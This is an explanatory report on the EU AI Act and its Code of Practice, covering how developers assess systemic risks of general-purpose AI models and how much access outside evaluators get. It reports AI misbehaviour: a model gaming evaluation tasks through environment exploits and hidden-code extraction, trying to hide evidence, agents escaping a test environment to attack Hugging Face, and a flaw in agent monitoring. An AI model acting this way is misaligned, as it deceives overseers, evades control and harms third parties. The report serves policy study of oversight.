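# Access for independent researchers to AI risk evaluations under the EU AI Act, and the limits of evaluation controlled by developers

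## What the AI Act requires of developers, and what access could mean

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates artificial intelligence according to the harm it might do. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", are the companies that build these models and place them on the EU market. Developers of the most capable models must assess those models' risks themselves, and they are accountable for the assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises this field. The Act gives outside researchers no right to read the assessment or carry out their own, but they have some partial routes to access, most of them through a voluntary Code of Practice.

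### Which models the duties cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines provide a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a model can still be classified differently than these criteria suggest if it is unusually narrow or unusually versatile. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

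The heavier duties apply to far fewer models, those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The impact may come from the model's reach alone or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

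The European Commission's *Article 51* text places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, but a developer can know it before anyone has tested the model. The Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office.

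Developers can contest the presumption when they notify the Commission, which they must do within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. They may argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Even the decision about whether a model needs a systemic-risk assessment can therefore start from evidence the developer gathered, in an exchange between the company and the Commission.

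### What developers must do, and who sees it

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires the developer to write technical documentation covering training, testing and "the results of its evaluation", and to give it to the AI Office and national authorities when they ask. The developer must also give companies that intend to build on the model separate documents about its capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

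That summary is the only item on the list that the article requires developers to make public. Developers give test results to the authorities, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the authorities obtain, including trade secrets. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

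For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds to this. The central duty, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is to "perform model evaluation", using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. The developer must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and must keep a record of it. Beyond evaluation, the developer has to:

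- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article does not list the risks to test for, set a minimum amount of testing, or mention outside evaluators. Read on its own, it would let a developer do all the required work with its own staff, as long as that work met the state of the art. Confidentiality applies here too.

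### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, contains most of the detail. Independent experts prepared it in consultation with industry and other groups. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright correspond to Article 53, while Safety and Security corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that have signed the Code or just the safety chapter (signatories) must write down in advance how they will manage risk, follow that process before release, and send the AI Office a Model Report on how they assessed and reduced the model's risks. The chapter also names four risks that every signatory must assess and provides for outside evaluators, whom Article 55 does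 not mention.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code confirms that a company can withdraw its signature at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission has told signatories that it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it. The Code has a weaker legal standing than a harmonised European standard, which is a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request. Developers may rely on the Code until such a standard exists, but under the Act, only following the standard gives them a formal presumption of compliance.

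In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Because that is the chapter that matters for outside scrutiny of risk, xAI is in the same position there as OpenAI or Google. Meta has not signed any part of the code, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent. In April 2026 the same page had listed 28 full signatories. Eight of those had been removed by September, none of them a leading model developer.

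A developer that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means explaining why its own methods are good enough to the European Commission, which then assesses the explanation. The developer's methods may or may not include independent testers. Only signatories make the Code's commitments to outsiders, so a researcher who wants to examine a model from Meta, which has not signed, cannot invoke them. But most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission.

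### When the duties apply

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It still prefers to talk with developers, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and regards its formal powers as a step for cases where talks fall short. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act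 Investigatory Powers* describes one set of them as covering, among other things, independent external evaluations of models. There has been little enforcement so far, and much of the law is untested.

Developers also usually check their own products under the Act's separate chapter on high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, in the wording that preceded amendments of July 2026, developers of most of the listed high-risk systems follow a procedure called internal control, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to certify products). Under *Annex VI*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its design process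 matches that documentation. Biometric systems can need an outside check, and products such as machinery or medical devices follow the procedures of their own sectoral laws. The Commission may later extend outside checks to the other listed systems. None of these rules apply yet, because the July amendments postponed the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

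### Four meanings of access

"Access" to a risk evaluation can mean four things, and a person may have one of them without the others.

The most limited form of access is reading the results, meaning what the tests found and how serious the developer judged the risk to be. Even a complete report is limited to the questions the developer chose and the answers it found.

Testing the model is more demanding, and testers can be given different levels of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of leading AI companies, distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs; grey-box access, which adds some internal information; and white-box access, which opens the model's full internals, including its weights. Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous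 Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators typically also have too little technical information and too little time. Their tests can therefore produce false negatives, missing abilities the model has. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without settling what that means in practice, and the same paper proposes three levels of access to clarify it. The paper also acknowledges that testers with deeper access could leak proprietary information, though it describes this as unlikely, and that helping testers takes up staff time.

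Access could also mean seeing how the developer made its assessment. If a developer reports that its model failed a test of hacking skill, whether that is reassuring depends on how many attempts the model had, what tools the testers gave it, and whether they tested a version that refuses dangerous requests. An outsider can't learn these details from the score alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts this material in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training details, source code, logs, documentation and records of how the organisation works. Only this kind of access would let an outsider find out which risks the developer considered and then dropped. The paper describes it, along with access to model internals, as highly limited at present.

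Researchers who gain access to a model are not necessarily free to publish what they find. An evaluator with deep access may have signed a contract that gives the developer a say over what is published. A researcher who tests a public chatbot from an ordinary account has signed no such contract, but the company can close the account or go to court. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes proposals for legal safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from prosecution or bans for their work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessors should disclose their results or how anyone should act on them.

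### Three kinds of outsider

Who the outside evaluators are matters as much as what access they get. Some are chosen by the developer. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research have tested models under this arrangement, as have the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The latter two are government bodies, but they too test models before release because the developer allows it. Evaluators chosen this way can get much more access than the public, but the developer decides whom to invite and on what terms, unless the Code requires otherwise.

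An expert appointed by the Commission has a stronger claim to access, because the Commission's legal powers back the request. The expert works on the Commission's questions and reports to it.

Independent researchers are appointed by neither the developer nor the AI Office. They may be university groups, journalists with technical skills or non-profit laboratories, and unlike appointed evaluators, they choose the question and decide what to publish. The term describes a role, so the same scientist could test a model under contract to its developer, later advise the AI Office, and then study another company's model independently, with far less information.

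The Act gives independent researchers no right to any of the four kinds of access. Developers give evaluation results and the supporting documents to the authorities in confidence. Article 55 requires developers to test their models but not to let anyone else test them. Neither article protects a person who publishes an unwelcome finding. Researchers can still pay to use a public service or download an open-weight model, within the developer's terms.

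The Code goes further for developers that have signed its safety chapter. They commit to giving some outside evaluators free access to their models after release and to not retaliating against good-faith testing. In some cases, they must also publish a summary of the Model Report. Researchers may benefit from these commitments, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and writes the summary.

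## How a developer tests its own model, and what its control affects

For each risk it has decided to assess, a signatory works out how the harm might come about, tests the model, estimates the risk, compares the estimate with limits it has set itself, and decides whether to go ahead. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired, describes these steps in detail. It also relies heavily on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art". The developer is the first to decide what these words mean for its model, though the AI Office can disagree when it reads the Model Report.

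### Scenarios and tests

Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes risk scenarios, which are accounts of how a given risk could turn into harm. The one-sentence measure requires only that the scenarios be appropriate, including in number and level of detail. But they affect later testing, because the Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people in the scenarios would be. For cyber offence, one scenario might involve an untrained teenager asking a chatbot for malware, and another a criminal gang with good programmers and its own software. A developer that writes only the teenager's scenario sets itself a low minimum, though it still has a general duty to use state-of-the-art methods. The developer also builds on the scenarios under Measure 3.3, when it traces the path from the model to the harm.

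Under Measure 3.2 of the Code, the developer chooses the test methods, as long as they suit the model and the risk and include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code's examples include question-and-answer sets, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. A model could answer written questions about virology well and still give a novice little help in a laboratory. The choice of method can therefore change the finding, even if the testers run each method properly.

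Appendix 3.1 requires these evaluations to be rigorous, with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself, which requires enough samples, repeated runs and test questions that were not in the training data. External validity means the result fairly indicates how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other people could get the same result from the same data and code. A developer may be able to show reproducibility by giving the materials to the AI Office, without any outside researcher repeating the test.

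Elicitation, the subject of Appendix 3.2, means getting a model to show its full ability. If testers do this badly, the model's score is too low. They can give the model more computing time, better prompts, tools, further training, or scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, act and try again. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

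Appendix 3.3 deals with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to call the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to bypass it. The developer decides which attacks to try and when to stop, and a short or unimaginative attack will make a weak filter look effective.

### Estimates, tiers and the decision

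The developer then has to use its test results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Measure 3.4 lets it express this estimate as a number, a position on a grid, or a word such as "moderate". Getting from a test score to a probability of harm requires many assumptions, for instance about how many people would try to misuse the model and what other obstacles they would face. Critics can at least check a numerical estimate against later events, which they can hardly do with "moderate".

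Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets limits in the form of risk tiers, which it defines and justifies in its own safety framework. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For risks other than the four that every signatory must assess, the developer can use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. If the model reaches a tier, the developer can still release it but needs the safeguards it has linked to that tier. If the model reaches the highest tier, the developer must also define a higher one.

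The developer must also apply a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after the assessment, and people circumventing safeguards. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin.

Measure 4.2 is strict by comparison. The developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. In the Model Report, the developer must justify its decision and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the developer itself determines whether the risks are acceptable, and all the earlier choices affect that determination.

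### One model, two scores

An invented example shows how much those choices can matter. A developer has 100 hacking tasks and has set a tier that starts at 50% success. Its testers give the model a plain prompt, no tools and one attempt at each task, and it solves 30%. A second team gives the same model tools, better prompts and more computing time, and it solves 55%. The first result puts the model below the tier, while the second means it needs the stronger safeguards. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because with 100 tasks the margin of error around 30% is about nine percentage points. Even if a safety margin of 10 points lowered the limit to 40%, the first team's result would still be below it.

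The number of attempts can have a similar effect. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and testers count a task as solved when either of two attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The model has crossed the tier without any new tools or training. The real gain would be smaller, since models tend to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. The right number of attempts depends on the scenario. An attacker who can retry easily gets many attempts, while one whose first failure alerts the victim may get only one.

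Developers differ on such points. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared what eight of them reported about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods. Anthropic reported results over five attempts for a long virology test, OpenAI reported results over twelve for hacking challenges, and Google used between ten and fifty attempts in its cyber tests. OpenAI also mentioned using versions of GPT-5 trained not to refuse requests, but did not specify in which tests. These differences make it hard to compare one company's scores with another's.

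For the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), the entry was "Not Mentioned". They may have tested carefully without publishing the work. The comparison also dates from November 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules. xAI has less excuse for the omission than Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba because it signed the safety chapter, though the Code requires it to describe its elicitation to the AI Office rather than to the public.

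### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a score. METR measures a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

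The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task ruled out. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
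|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it noted that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

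The outside evaluator still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it fell short of the most serious level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own framework. The evaluator could not trust its own measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

The example is not evidence of developer bias, because OpenAI did not do the scoring, but it shows how much discretion a developer would have. A company with these data could truthfully report 11.3 hours and leave the rest out of its public summary. In its Model Report, a signatory would have to tell the AI Office how it had scored the test and attach at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in one attempt out of ten, five random samples would contain no cheating about 59% of the time. The AI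 Office can ask for more samples, but something would have to prompt it to do so.

### The conflict of interest

The usual argument against self-assessment is that the company running the tests also earns money from the release, which a bad result can delay. This can bias the results even if nobody lies, because most of the steps above allow several defensible choices, and the people choosing often know which one would let the product go out on time. An alarmingly high score also makes people look for a mistake in the test, while a reassuring one may not be checked again. The Code addresses some of this by requiring developers to give their test teams enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

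*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for assessors who have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, criticises policy debates for concentrating on tests by developers' own staff and contractors. METR falls between a contractor and an independent tester because it takes no payment from the companies for its assessments but works under agreements with them.

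Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October 2026. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

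*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of developers, though it covers what they promise rather than how they test. It scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and several measured their own risk against what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The Code now requires signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks.

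Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores have limitations. The scores measure the contents of the documents rather than the companies' conduct, scoring involves judgement, and low marks may be natural in a field this young. One of the study's authors also contributed to the earlier work that the benchmark came from. Still, a framework with vague limits gives the company that wrote it more freedom when it makes a decision, and the conflict-of-interest argument is about that freedom.

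Outsiders who have examined the same system as the developer provide more direct evidence. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary of a 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

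Other outside tests have been reassuring. METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR evaluated both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says this review did not change its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

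Outsiders have found things that the developer had missed, and they have also reached reassuring conclusions. None of these cases involved a developer and an independent team running the same test separately and publishing both results. The cases show that a second evaluator is useful, which would be true even if developers had no conflict of interest.

### What outsiders could see of the Hugging Face incident

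In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, into its offices to study how the agents had behaved. On 26 August, the researchers published a 91-page report and OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

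In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed seven questions with the company on 29 July. Nearly everything they read dated from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope.

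METR had recently published its own list of questions for such cases, and the agreement left out some of the most important: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR acknowledges an investigation that also covered root causes could take weeks or months. METR also acknowledges that a narrower one can get basic facts out sooner.

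OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the researchers, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. With the extra data they corrected at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a joint project, but it was an agent's name.

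The researchers also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search for it themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They could still state that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This gives readers some protection that the evaluation of the monitoring system lacked.

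METR's need for future access also limited its report, although OpenAI did not impose this limit. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. But an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to be careful about tone even when the company asks for nothing.

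Press accounts have been more critical. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* stressed that OpenAI had dictated the terms and noted that the incident had lasted two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth than the outsiders covered their part. The outsiders did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's account of the period the outsiders did not cover.

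Later agreements have loosened some of these terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations for longer assessments. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, he reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI still approves many of the individual assessors and can choose which staff they talk to.

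### The case for developers testing their own models

Developers have advantages as testers. They know how they trained the model, can examine every version of it, and can test it for months before anyone outside hears of it. Even the Hugging Face investigators needed OpenAI's staff to explain how their data had been put together. Testing in-house also avoids the risk of leaks to rivals, which AI companies worry about, according to The Straits Times.

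Under the AI Act, developers are also responsible for assessing the risk, and they can be fined for failing to do so. This should encourage careful testing, but it can also make developers cautious about what they put in writing. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own safety frameworks, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a rule gives developers a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely.

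Developers sometimes report against their own interest. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an internal model that the company failed to contain, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. The report is limited evidence of candour, because the incident involved an attack on another company and would have been hard to keep quiet. The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved, some of which involved attempts to hide evidence. METR took this as a good sign, because a company that notices and shares such behaviour would be more likely to catch something worse. It added that future models that appear to behave better may only have learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out.

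### Bias, or too little time and method

A low estimate of risk does not by itself show that a developer was biased. Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable, whoever does the testing, so an honest team in a hurry will tend to make the same error as a team that wants a low score. A better test is whether evaluators with no stake in the release run into the same problem. METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol and could not produce a reliable figure, so the method was at fault in that case.

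The same is true of part of the Hugging Face investigation. Each transcript was extremely long, so the three researchers had to give most of the reading to AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues describe these agents as much less reliable than human researchers. Much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Full independence from OpenAI would not have solved this, though more time would probably have helped.

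However, the developer is sometimes responsible for a lack of time, because it usually decides when to release the model. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a company gives its testers only five because it has fixed a launch date, commercial pressure has affected the result, even if the testers are honest.

A developer also has less excuse for lacking a method when a competitor has already found one. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where combining the best practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices combined would score only 39%. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow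 from older industries, while risk analysis may need methods that are not yet fully developed. If so, poor tests are partly a scientific problem, but having nobody inside the company with the standing to challenge them is mostly a choice. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Setting the rules for a test before running it would make bias easier to detect. METR could call 11.3 hours its standard result because its normal practice was already to count cheating as failure. Under the Code, a signatory must confirm its framework, including the risk tiers, at least two weeks before release, when much of the testing may already be over. Appendix 3 does not require the signatory to settle its elicitation methods or scoring rules before it sees the results.

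## How a developer decides which risks to assess

Before a developer that has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* writes scenarios or runs tests, it has to decide which risks to examine. Under Measure 2.1, it must include four risks that the Code calls "specified systemic risks". It has to find any others itself, by listing candidates and judging whether each one is systemic. If it decides that a candidate is not systemic, it does not have to assess it further.

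### The four automatic risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code defines the risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables an attack or accident, for instance by making weapons easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
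- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A developer may conclude that its model poses little danger in one of these areas, but it has to assess the risk first. The definitions leave some room for argument in borderline cases. For example, a developer could say that a model which helps petty criminals write convincing emails does not enable "sophisticated" attacks.

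### How other risks get onto the list

For all other risks, the developer starts from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When it compiles its list, the developer must also draw on the appendix's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent, and risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes.

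The developer must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office can therefore bring a risk to a developer's attention, but the developer still makes the first judgement about whether the risk is systemic.

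To make that judgement, the developer looks at the nature of each candidate. Appendix 1.2.1 gives three "essential characteristics", all from the Act's definition of systemic risk:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on the model.

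The Code also lists six "contributing" characteristics, such as harm that happens quickly, is hard to reverse, or grows with the number of users, but does not specify how much weight they carry. Another part of the appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk, from hacking ability to "discriminatory bias" and the size of the user base. The developer considers all of this and decides which candidate risks are systemic. The Code sets no minimum number, so a developer could complete the process with only the four automatic risks.

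### A cyberattack and a mental health crisis

Large-scale cyberattack, for example, is on the list from the start, so the developer can write scenarios for it without first checking whether it meets the three tests.

It is less certain that a developer will assess harm to the mental health of people who use chatbots heavily. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) describe concerns about sycophantic models, which flatter and agree with users and whose conversations have in some cases led to delusions and self-harm. The Code names public mental health as an example, so the developer should at least consider this harm.

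For a popular model, the risk should pass the second and third tests fairly easily, because harm to public health counts towards a significant impact on the market and many companies can build companion apps on the same model. The first test is harder to pass. A developer could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because flattery takes no advanced ability and older, weaker chatbots also flatter their users. Another could respond that newer models hold longer and more convincing conversations, which makes emotional dependence more likely.

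The disagreement is over the word "specific", which could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk, or that they pose more of it than other models do. Mental health risks would probably be excluded under the first reading but could be included under the second. The Code lists "increases with model capabilities" as a contributing characteristic, which suggests that an increase alone may not be enough to make a risk specific, but this does not settle the question.

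If the developer drops the risk, it does not have to write scenarios about vulnerable users, test how the model responds to them over weeks of conversation, or decide whether the risk is acceptable. The duty to assess harmful manipulation would not necessarily cover it, because a chatbot that agrees with a lonely person's delusions is not strategically targeting a large population.

Incident reporting could return mental health to the list, but only after someone had been harmed. According to *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in drafting the code, signatories must report serious harm to a person's health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. They must then take such incidents into account when they next identify risks.

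### How discrimination left the main list

The drafters changed the list of risks in every version of the Code, and the place of discrimination changed with it.

| Version | Main list of risks | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six risks | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five risks: the final four, in similar terms, plus discrimination | On the main list, if large-scale and illegal |
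| Third draft, March 2025 | No risks to fundamental rights as such | On an optional list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Four specified risks | An example to consider |

The first two drafts drew several kinds of criticism. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) wanted the first draft to describe discrimination more broadly. It objected to the word "large-scale" because that might lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom equality law most needs to protect. It also objected to "illegal" because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

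*EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments*, a blog post on the site of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, criticised the same draft for different reasons. It warned that effort spent on some of the listed categories could leave too few resources for risks with better evidence. It also expressed doubt that developers could handle those risks by looking at a model without its context of use.

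The second draft introduced a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to infrastructure. It kept large-scale discrimination on the main list, although Torchio and Goodger write that it made this risk optional. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs asked signatories to commit to "selecting" the systemic risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". That draft moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to the optional list.

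CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' explanation that other rules dealt with these risks better. They mentioned data protection law, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems. CDT found gaps in each of these laws. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a company can build a very capable model without running such a service. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems mostly bind the companies that make the final product, and those companies may be unable to remove a bias that comes from the underlying model.

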